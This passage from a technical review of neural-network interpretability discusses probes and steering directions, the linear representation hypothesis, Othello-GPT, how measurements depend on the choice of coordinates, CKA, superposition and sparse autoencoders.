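|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
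| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of states with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference of averages again steered better than the probe, and here it also detected concepts as well as the probe did. The probe may not have detected them better because there were too few examples. A probe gains its advantage by learning how the noise on different axes is related, and 144 examples give little information about that in a space with thousands of axes. The low scores for PCA don't rule out PCA of matched pairs, because the pairs here were random. About half of them would contain two states of the same class, whose difference doesn't include the concept.

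Im and Li used matched pairs in a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model. When they steered the model towards refusing requests, the difference of averages reached 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 for a trained classifier and 64 for PCA on the differences within pairs. In their plots for a related behaviour, examples with and without the behaviour differed in a direction almost perpendicular to the one PCA found. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which was evidently not the shift the pairs had in common.

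These results favour the difference of averages for changing a concept, and a probe for reading one when there is enough data. But all the steering scores are modest. In *AxBench*, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, almost four times the score of the best procedure in the table.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Each of these procedures will generally return a direction even if the network doesn't represent the concept along one. Researchers often justify them by citing the linear representation hypothesis, a phrase that doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. Lee and colleagues found that 447 new papers used the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022.

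The *strong* form of the hypothesis is that networks represent all the features they use as directions. Several clear exceptions refute it, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The *weak* form is that networks represent some features as directions. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that a feature that failed the test wasn't one of the "some". Successes don't establish a general law either, since finding a direction for sentiment is no evidence that there is one for legality.

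In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a third form, which consists of three claims about a concept such as gender: the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", all lie along one line; a linear probe can measure the concept; and adding a vector can change it. These claims correspond roughly to what the procedures above are designed to find. Park and colleagues showed that the claims agree in a model's final layer under a suitable inner product. The experiments on steering show that they can disagree in the middle layers under the ordinary inner product.

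Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim must name the model, layer, feature and dataset. The feature is then linearly represented at that layer if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ make the average error of $Wh+b$ on that dataset smaller than a stated tolerance. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, which requires an intervention to test. The feature must be named precisely because the same word can refer to different features. For example, one study used "gender" to mean the step from "king" to "queen", while another used it to mean assumptions about a nurse's sex.

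Results this precise each cover very little, and researchers would have to start again with every new model, although some results may carry over. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map between the states of two models, then used the map to transfer probes from one to the other. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred differences of averages did less well in 11 of 12 cases, with 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect.

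### Word analogies

Word vectors provided the best-known early evidence for concept directions, and they also show why the dataset matters. An analogy test asks, for example, what "king" is to as "man" is to "woman". The answer is the word whose vector has the smallest angle to

$$g(\text{king}) + g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man}).$$

This is the difference of averages with just one example on each side.

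GloVe, a set of word vectors published in 2014, got 75 per cent of such questions right. In 2016 Gladkova and colleagues introduced a broader test, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe scored below 30 per cent on it. Some relations are much harder than others, so an overall score depends heavily on which relations the test contains. ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)* lists one set of vectors that scored 61.0 per cent on one type of relation and 9.1 per cent on another.

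The score also depends on how the direction is estimated. According to the ACL page, methods that use many pairs for a relation do considerably better than those that use a single pair. If each pair's difference is the relation's vector plus independent noise, averaging the differences of 49 pairs makes the noise seven times smaller. A method that uses one pair can therefore score low even when the direction exists, because one pair is too few to find it.

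Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose results Lee and colleagues summarise, tested which relations are linear in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. For each relation, they tried to predict the state for a fact's object from the state for its subject using a single linear map. This worked for relations whose words often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. An earlier study by Hernandez and colleagues found the same contrast even though the models knew both kinds of fact well, so a network can evidently learn a relation without representing it linearly.

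### Black or white, mine or yours

The choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of dataset. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello, in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move 99.99 per cent of the time.

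Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the figure of about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same network but changed the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of squares classified correctly.

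| Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

Adding the new directions to the state also changed the predicted moves as expected. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), reports almost the same accuracy for the new labels, rising from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent through the layers.

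This is because the network predicts moves for both players, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent, so labelling discs "mine" and "yours" lets the same rule work on every turn. To get a disc's colour, one must combine this label with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. If we write "mine" as +1, "yours" as −1, Black's turn as +1 and White's turn as −1, the disc is black exactly when the product of the two values is +1. This is the matching rule from the previous section, which no linear network can learn. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

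This network represents the board linearly in terms of "mine or yours" but nonlinearly in terms of "black or white". A linear probe may therefore fail only because the analyst tested the wrong concept, and the method gives no indication of which concept to try next.

### What a probe score is worth

The 75 per cent for "black or white" might still seem to show that the network has a partial linear representation of colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tests such claims by comparing each probe's score with a *floor*, the score that a classifier can reach from simple facts about the input without using the network's state. The *ceiling* is the best score possible from the whole input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

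$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

Nanda and colleagues give one possible floor for the Othello network. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game, without looking at the moves, is right 61.8 per cent of the time. The ceiling is 100 per cent, because the list of moves determines the board completely. The best linear probe for "mine or yours" closes about 99 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. The best one for "black or white" closes about 35 per cent, which puts its accuracy at about 75 per cent. That improvement over the floor may have little to do with colour because, as Li and colleagues note, a linear function of the moves is enough to tell occupied squares from empty ones. If a classifier that knew only which squares were occupied could also reach 75 per cent, the probe's score would be no evidence that the network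 represents colour linearly.

Garg re-examined four published claims, that networks represent geography, the Othello board, truth and the demographics of their users. Some held up, but the text itself largely explained others. The same caution applies to the detection scores in *AxBench*. A classifier that only counted the words in each passage scored 0.914, so most of the 0.942 for the difference of averages could come from vocabulary. This doesn't show that the network lacks directions for those concepts, because a probe can't improve much on word counts that already score so high.

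## Which results depend on the choice of coordinates?

In the four-direction example, the best probe pointed 39 degrees away from the difference of averages. That angle depends on the coordinates used for the internal states. We can often rewrite a network so that these coordinates change but every output stays the same. If a measurement changes when we do this, it is not determined by the function the network computes.

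In a hidden layer of two ReLU units, tripling every weight into the second unit triples its activation, and dividing every weight out of it by three then keeps the network's outputs the same. For example, if the weights to some output are $(2,6)$, the states $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ produce weighted sums of 2 and 8. After the rescaling, the weights are $(2,2)$, the states are $(1,0)$ and $(1,3)$, and the sums are still 2 and 8. But the cosine between the two states has fallen from 0.71 to 0.32.

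When the nonlinear function sets negative values to zero, the only linear changes of coordinates that preserve the result are this kind of stretching and reordering the units, for the same reason that only single units satisfy the units' law. When a state passes from one matrix $W_1$ to another matrix $W_2$ with no nonlinear function in between, any invertible matrix $A$ can change the coordinates without changing the result. Replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ turns each state $h$ into $Ah$, and the result stays the same.

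### What survives a rewriting

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates they survive. In this table, rotations include reflections.

| Change of coordinates | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Rank, the dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace lies inside another |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | All of the above, plus angles, principal components and nearest neighbours |
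| Rotation alone | All of the above, plus lengths and distances |

Stretching an axis changes angles and, less obviously, the direction that PCA finds. The four states $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ had $(1,1)$ as their first component, with 80 per cent of the variance. If we stretch the second axis threefold, that component becomes $(1,3)$, but PCA on the stretched states gives about $(0.6,3)$, with 94 per cent of the variance. A difference of averages still picks out the same direction, because the difference for the rewritten states is $Ad$, the original difference $d$ in the new coordinates.

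Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a model must hold under at least every change of coordinates that the architecture permits at the place where the analyst recorded the states. On this view, an analyst can't consider only rotations if the architecture also permits other changes.

Llama and many other transformers divide each state in the residual stream by its length before a layer processes it. This makes angles in their residual streams less dependent on the choice of coordinates than angles in the two-unit layer above. The surrounding weights can absorb a rotation of the whole stream, and the division removes any uniform scaling. Neither change affects angles. Stretching a single axis does affect them, but it also changes the lengths of different states by different factors, which no fixed set of weights can undo.

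### Displacements and probes

A displacement is a difference between two states, so it changes as the states do, from $v$ to $Av$. A probe has to keep giving the same readings. If $w'$ is the rewritten probe, then $w'\cdot Ah$ must equal $w\cdot h$ for every state, which gives

$$w' = (A^{-1})^{\top}w,$$

where $\top$ means swapping rows and columns. With the second axis stretched threefold, the displacement $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,3)$, but the probe $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,\tfrac13)$. The probe's reading of the displacement is still 2. The two vectors used to point the same way, though, and now their cosine is 0.6.

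Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can turn a probe into a displacement consistently in all coordinates without additional information, such as an agreed inner product. Adding a probe's raw weights to a state therefore gives a result that depends on the choice of coordinates.

The conversion $\Sigma w$ from the previous section still works after a change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the states provides the missing information. When the coordinates change by an invertible matrix $A$, $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$ and $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$, so $\Sigma w$ becomes $A\Sigma w$, as a displacement should. In coordinates where the noise has the same variance in every direction, the idealised best probe and the difference of averages point the same way. The angle between reading and steering directions therefore depends partly on the coordinates that training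 produced.

### Queries and keys

An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that brings in information from other tokens. It multiplies one token's state by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a *query* $q$, and another token's state by a matrix $W_K$ to get a *key* $k$. The inner product $q\cdot k$ determines how much information the first token takes from the second.

Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so stretching one axis of the keys threefold and shrinking the same axis of the queries threefold leaves the output unchanged. If this is the second axis, the cosine between the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ falls from 0.71 to 0.32, as it did for the hidden states. In general, replacing $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(\Lambda^{-1})^\top W_K$ preserves the dot products for any invertible $\Lambda$.

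Many models also rotate queries and keys, one pair of axes at a time, by angles that depend on each token's position. According to Yao and colleagues, this leaves only rewritings that rotate or scale each pair as a whole. Different pairs can still have different scales, so the cosines remain arbitrary.

KeyDiff, a method from 2025, saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two versions of the same model could therefore discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues propose measuring the difference between two keys by

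$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = \text{the average of } \big(q\cdot(k_1-k_2)\big)^2 \text{ over the queries that occur.}$$

This is the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other, and it is the same in every version.

A trained network has one particular set of weights, so its angles are definite numbers. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want evidence that the angles recur across training runs before anyone draws general conclusions from them. They sometimes do recur, as in the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues started from small weights. Weight decay also penalises some sets of weights more than others that compute the same function. Weights of 3 and $\tfrac13$ in successive layers have the same product as two weights of 1, but their squares add up to about 9.1 instead of 2.

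So angles may still be useful. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, and it may well work because training tends to put keys in convenient coordinates. But the argument shows that this depends on the training and not on the function.

### The causal inner product

The last step of a language model allows the same freedom in choosing coordinates. The score of a word is $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final state and $g(y)$ is the word's vector, so replacing $g(y)$ with $Ag(y)$ and $f(x)$ with $(A^{-1})^\top f(x)$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every probability unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, concluded that there is no particular reason to expect the ordinary inner product to be meaningful here, and they looked for an inner product that is.

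They started from concepts that can vary independently of each other, which they call *causally separable*. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "English to French" and "English to Russian" are not separable, because a word can't be changed from English into both French and Russian at once. A *causal inner product* is one that makes separable concepts perpendicular.

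To find one without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues assumed that the language of a randomly chosen vocabulary word says little about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with each word counted once, this leads to

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C = u\cdot C^{-1}v.$$

The assumption leaves one number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them.

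Suppose the vectors for "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. Then gender is $(1,0)$ and French is $(1,1)$, with an ordinary cosine of 0.71. For these four words,

$$C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&8\end{pmatrix},$$

and $\langle(1,0),(1,1)\rangle_C = 0$. The formula also gives a steering vector for gender, $C^{-1}(1,0)$, which points along $(1,-1)$. Adding $(1,-1)$ to the final state raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 1 and doesn't change the score of "roi" relative to "king". Adding $(1,0)$ would have raised both. Because $C$ changes along with the word vectors, the causal inner product has the same value in all coordinates, which meets the demand that Yao and colleagues make.

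Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, except for related ones such as different verb endings. To their surprise, the ordinary inner product did almost as well in this model. In Gemma 2B, however, the ordinary inner product failed while the causal one still worked. Steering also went largely as predicted. After "Long live the", a strong enough push along the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word and removed "king" from the five most likely. In the test for side effects, the push barely changed the odds of "King" over "king".

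### Would anything be perpendicular?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) objected that nearly everything looks perpendicular under these conditions. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016.

The matrix $C^{-1}$ makes the problem worse. Using it amounts to *whitening* the word vectors, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, which pushes them apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. Real models have far more words than dimensions, so the vectors become only approximately perpendicular.

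The objection is especially damaging to a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). It reports that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Suppose we form a category from three arbitrary words whose vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ are perpendicular and have length one. The category's average is $m=(a+b+c)/3$. The step from the category to its first member is $a-m$, and $(a-m)\cdot m = \tfrac13-\tfrac13 = 0$. The relation therefore holds for any category built this way, even if its members are unrelated in meaning.

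Golechha and colleagues found the same geometry in Gemma 2B for nonsense categories like this one, and also when they replaced the trained word vectors with random ones. They also found that words for joy were roughly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, though they had expected opposites to have negative values along it. This is much weaker evidence than the result with random vectors, because joy and sadness are both emotions and their words could reasonably have much in common.

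However, the objection doesn't weaken the evidence for concept directions. If whitening made every word vector perpendicular to every other, the step from "king" to "queen" would also be perpendicular to the step from "man" to "woman". Park and colleagues found instead that, for 26 of the 27 concepts (all but the step from a thing to its part), a word pair lined up with the direction estimated from the concept's other pairs far better than random pairs did. Whitening doesn't explain these parallel steps, so they must reflect something the model learned, but it can explain most of the perpendicularity between concepts. Perpendicular concepts would count as evidence only if their inner products were clearly smaller than those of random vectors. Researchers still use the causal inner product, for example to study languages in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026).

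### Comparing different networks

Two separately trained networks have no common coordinates and may not even have the same number of units. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore thought this refuted the idea that a concept's meaning lies in its position in a state space. They argued that we can't say two networks share a concept unless we first know that their axes mean the same thing.

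Laakso and Cottrell (1998; longer version 2000), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing networks by the distances between their hidden states instead of by their axes. Their method runs both networks on the same $m$ inputs, measures all $m(m-1)/2$ pairwise distances between hidden states in each network, and correlates the two lists. Rotating or uniformly scaling either network's hidden space doesn't change the correlation, and the networks can have different numbers of hidden units.

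They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes:

- *real*: 12 light readings as decimals
- *binary*: the same readings as 96 binary digits
- *Gaussian*: the same readings, each spread over five units
- *sequential*: only the sample's position in a list sorted by colour, as three digits

With three hidden units, correlations between networks that used the same code were above 0.87. Correlations between networks that used different codes were still above 0.8, except in comparisons with the sequential code, where they were somewhat lower.

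Laakso and Cottrell took this to mean that individuals with different "sensory systems" can represent the world similarly. But three of the codes were similar to begin with. Distances between inputs correlated at nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian codes, and at about 0.6 between either of those and the binary code. Only the sequential code differed much from the others. In a second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on the real and sequential codes was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

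The evidence about network size is better. Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units that shared a code had an average correlation of 0.93. The correlation between their hidden states and their inputs was only 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential code.

Even a correlation of 0.93 may be little evidence of which colours a network treats as alike. Suppose two networks each represent five equally common colours as five points, one per colour. The distance between any two points is either 1 or 1.3, and the distances in one network are unrelated to those in the other. The correlation is still about 0.92 on average, because both networks put samples of the same colour together. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method and found that colour networks did develop consistent arrangements that matched human judgements, but that in networks that recognised faces,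 the relations between faces could vary between networks.

### Alignment and its blind spots

Other methods compare the states themselves. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the two networks' states, with one row per input and each network's average state subtracted. If the networks have equally many units, *Procrustes alignment* finds the rotation $Q$ that makes $YQ$ as close as possible to $X$. If the SVD of $Y^\top X$ is $USV^\top$, then $Q=UV^\top$. The sum of the squared differences between $X$ and $YQ$ measures how far apart the networks are.

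*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, needs no rotation and allows different numbers of units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Its linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine between the networks' similarity matrices, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which hold the inner products between all pairs of states. A score of 1 means that the states match up to rotation and uniform scaling.

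CKA can be below 1 for two networks that compute the same function. For four states at the corners of a square, stretching one axis threefold gives a CKA of 0.78 with the original. A measure unaffected by invertible linear maps would avoid this, but Kornblith and colleagues showed that such a measure gives every pair of networks the same score when there are at least as many units as inputs and the states are linearly independent. Using many more inputs than units avoids this problem.

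CKA can also be high when one network lacks a concept that the other represents. Suppose two networks both place animals at +3 and plants at −3 on one axis. On a second axis, the first network places large things at +1 and small things at −1, while the second network uses the same values for edible and poisonous things. If the three distinctions are independent across the inputs, CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, even though size can't be read from the second network's states. The score is high because CKA, like PCA, gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most.

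Noise causes a related problem for distances. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that a full set of distances captures what any linear readout could extract, but only after a transformation makes the noise equal in every direction.

These choices affect the *Platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues (2024), a much larger claim that different networks are converging on a common representation. Yao and colleagues point out that whether this is true depends on which changes of coordinates count as harmless. Convergence on a small sample of inputs is nearly guaranteed if all invertible linear maps count, but models of different sizes will hardly ever converge if only rotations do. The usual tests fall between these two standards, and their results hold only for the inputs tested, since two networks can agree on one set of inputs and differ on another.

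Sadeghi and Becker transfer probes and steering vectors between models. This is a more specific test than a single similarity score because it shows which concepts carry over and whether they can still be read or changed.

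## How can one state hold many concepts and their roles?

A probe reads one concept from a state, but a state in the middle of a sentence has to hold many concepts at once. A basis has only as many vectors as there are units, and the text a language model processes surely involves more concepts than the few thousand units of its residual stream. A larger stream would ease this shortage, but the state also has to represent the role each concept plays. "The dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" contain the same concepts, so a state that held only a list of concepts would be the same for both.

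A large space has many more nearly perpendicular directions than basis vectors. Researchers call the properties that a state encodes *features*, and a network can store more features than it has units if their directions overlap a little, which is called *superposition*.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer of two units has to store three features. Their directions can be

$$w_1=(1,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

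which are 120 degrees apart. If $f_i$ is the amount of feature $i$, the state is $h=f_1w_1+f_2w_2+f_3w_3$. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the inner product of the state with its direction.

| Active features | Readings | With a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each feature's reading includes some of the other features, an error known as *interference*. The floor removes this error when only one feature is active. When two are active, the floor removes the third feature's reading, but the two active features read at half their amounts. When all three are active, the state is the same as when none are.

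The scheme therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is independently active 10 per cent of the time, the readings with the floor are exactly right 97 per cent of the time, compared with only 50 per cent if each is active half the time.

Five features at intervals of 72 degrees need a higher threshold. With one active, the readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so setting negative readings to zero leaves two false positives. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading beforehand removes them but lowers the correct reading to 0.69.

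*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two features stored in a single unit. If their directions are +1 and −1, the state is $f_1-f_2$. No linear readout can explain more than half of each feature's variance. A readout that sets negative values to zero recovers $f_1$ from the state and $f_2$ from its negative, with errors only when both features are active. As the features get rarer, the unexplained share of the variance falls towards zero. This kind of storage depends on the same nonlinear function that made the simple laws for concepts fail.

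In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. Their network multiplies a list of features $f$ by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter state $h$, then approximates the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$. A linear network could do no better than keep the principal components. With the ReLU and sparse features, training packed more features into the state than it has dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how this appears in the matrix $W^\top W$, whose entries are the inner products between feature directions. The off-diagonal entries are close to zero when there is little compression and grow as compression increases.

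A unit that responds to several features is *polysemantic*, but this alone doesn't show superposition. In the earlier two-unit network, both units responded to concept A, with the pattern $(1,1)$, and to concept B, with the pattern $(1,-1)$. Those patterns are perpendicular, so a change of basis separates them completely, whereas no change of basis can completely separate three features in a plane.

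### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent. *Linear representation* means the state is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the amount of its feature. *Linear access* means each feature also has a fixed probe whose inner product with the state gives that amount to within a small error $\epsilon$. In the three-feature example, the representation is exactly linear, but the linear readings are off by 0.5 even when only one feature is active.

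A nonlinear method can do much better. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of all three features leaves the state unchanged. For example, the amounts $(1,0.2,0)$ and $(2,1.2,1)$ give the same state. If amounts can't be negative, choosing the list with the smallest total recovers the right amounts whenever at least one feature is absent. For the state in this example, the floor would give $(0.9,0,0)$ and miss the second feature. When there are more concepts than units, a state can be many different mixtures, and a preference for few active features gives a rule for choosing among them.

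Suppose that there are $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. The number of units needed grows as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Method of reading | Units |
|---|---|
| Smallest total | $k\log(m/k)$ is enough |
| Linear probes | $k^2\log m$ is enough, and at least $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$ are necessary |

The first result comes from the theory of compressed sensing, and Garg and colleagues proved the results for linear probes.

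The proof that $k^2\log m$ units are enough uses each feature's own direction as its probe. If no two directions have a cosine above $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features cause a total error below $\epsilon$. Random directions meet this condition if there are enough units. For a million features, ten active at once and an error below 0.5, the proof requires about 22,000 units. Having a billion features instead would raise this only to about 33,000, while keeping a million but having twenty active at once would raise it to about 88,000.

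The lower bound must hold for any choice of probes. The table of every probe's response to every feature should have entries near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. Its rank can't exceed the number of units, but a table this close to the identity matrix needs a high rank. With too few units, any large enough group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes. This produces so many interfering pairs that some probe picks up interference from at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these push its reading in the same direction, and if they are all active, the error exceeds $\epsilon$.

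Both bounds cover the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 50 features are active, each with an amount of 1, the other 49 could shift a reading by 49/64, or 0.77, if their contributions all had the same sign. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical error is 7/64, or 0.11. A network that tolerates occasional mistakes can therefore store more than the bounds imply.

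Adding a threshold to each probe raises the limit by at most a constant factor. A threshold can remove small errors from a probe's output, but it can't change which of two weighted sums is larger. If a state without the feature has a higher sum than a state with it, no threshold classifies both correctly.

The feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular either. For example, let $c_1,c_2,\dots$, $p$ and $q$ be nearly perpendicular unit vectors, and let feature $i$ have the direction $c_i+3p$ and the probe $c_i+3q$. The cosine between any two feature directions is then about 0.9, and the cosine between a feature direction and its own probe is only about 0.1. Yet each probe still reads about 1 for its own feature and about 0 for the others. This requires long vectors. If the directions and probes all have lengths close to 1, each probe must point roughly along its feature's direction,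 and different feature directions must be nearly perpendicular.

These results show how much a layer can store, which may be more than a trained layer actually stores. The next layer also computes only one weighted sum per unit, so it can't read out every stored feature separately. Computing new features can take more room than storing them, as Shi and colleagues report for certain families of yes-or-no tasks.

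### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained network, nobody knows the features or their directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to find them from recorded states. Its single hidden layer usually has many more units than the state has dimensions. For a state $h$, it computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a learned direction, and $z$ lists how much of each direction to add. Training minimises the average of

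$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

while keeping the columns of $W_d$ at length one. Without that restriction, training could make the amounts tiny and the columns long. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total amount, which makes $z$ sparse. In the three-feature example, it selects $(1,0.2,0)$, with a total of 1.2, over $(2,1.2,1)$, with a total of 4.2.

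The penalty also makes the amounts too small. If the state is exactly one learned direction, the loss is $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=1-\lambda/2$ instead of 1. A *top-k* autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations. A ReLU encoder is a set of linear probes with thresholds, so the limit on linear access applies to it. A network could in principle hold features that no such encoder can read.

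Researchers have used autoencoders to find directions that are easy to interpret and that affect the output. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) cites a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in a language model in 2024. When they amplified it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used features of this kind to explain how a model writes poems and answers simple questions.

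It is harder to tell whether an autoencoder has found the features that the network itself uses. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", whose expected features they could list in advance. Each feature was a word in a position, such as "actor" as the subject. They recorded states from three language models and three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Top-k autoencoders trained without labels explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance in these states. Zhang and McCoy also measured how often a feature was more active in a sentence that contained its concept than in one that didn't. The scores ranged from 73 to 98 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Autoencoders trained with labels scored 97 to 100 per cent, so an autoencoder could represent the expected features,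 but training without labels didn't always find them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests of four types of autoencoder on artificial states built from known features. Three of the four explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. On states from real language models, versions with frozen random components did as well as fully trained ones on tests of reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing.

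A simple case shows how random directions can reconstruct states well. Among 100 random directions in a plane, at least one will be within a few degrees of almost any state, so the encoder only has to choose that one. Matching a state in thousands of dimensions takes far more directions, but the encoder can still combine the ones that happen to fit. The paper proposes a similar explanation but doesn't claim to have confirmed it. It presents the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. A high score means little unless it beats a random baseline.

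The loss can also lead to the wrong features. Suppose a network represents "dog" as $(1,0)$ and adds $(0,0.5)$ for a poodle or $(0,-0.5)$ for a beagle. An autoencoder with one direction for "dog" and one for each breed's difference needs a total amount of 1.5 to reconstruct a poodle. With one direction along $(1,0.5)$ and another along $(1,-0.5)$, it needs only 1.12. Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is lower without any direction for "dog". Shi and colleagues call this problem *feature splitting* and warn that an autoencoder can score well despite it.

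Different sets of directions can reconstruct the same states, so separate training runs can find different ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar performance doesn't guarantee reproducible features. The network studied is the same every time, so the differences must come from the autoencoders.

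Autoencoders leave part of each state unexplained, which researchers call "dark matter". Even 2 per cent of the variance can strongly affect the output, as the small differences between "give" and "gibe" did in Bullinaria's network.

### The objection from constituent structure

A complete and correct list of features would still leave out which concept fills which role, such as who bites whom. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made this a general objection to neural networks as theories of the mind. They considered the obvious fix of building the role into the feature, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set John-subject, loves, Mary-object.

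This works for one clause but fails for two. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". One could add more specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, but then the number of features approaches the number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. Even these features wouldn't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

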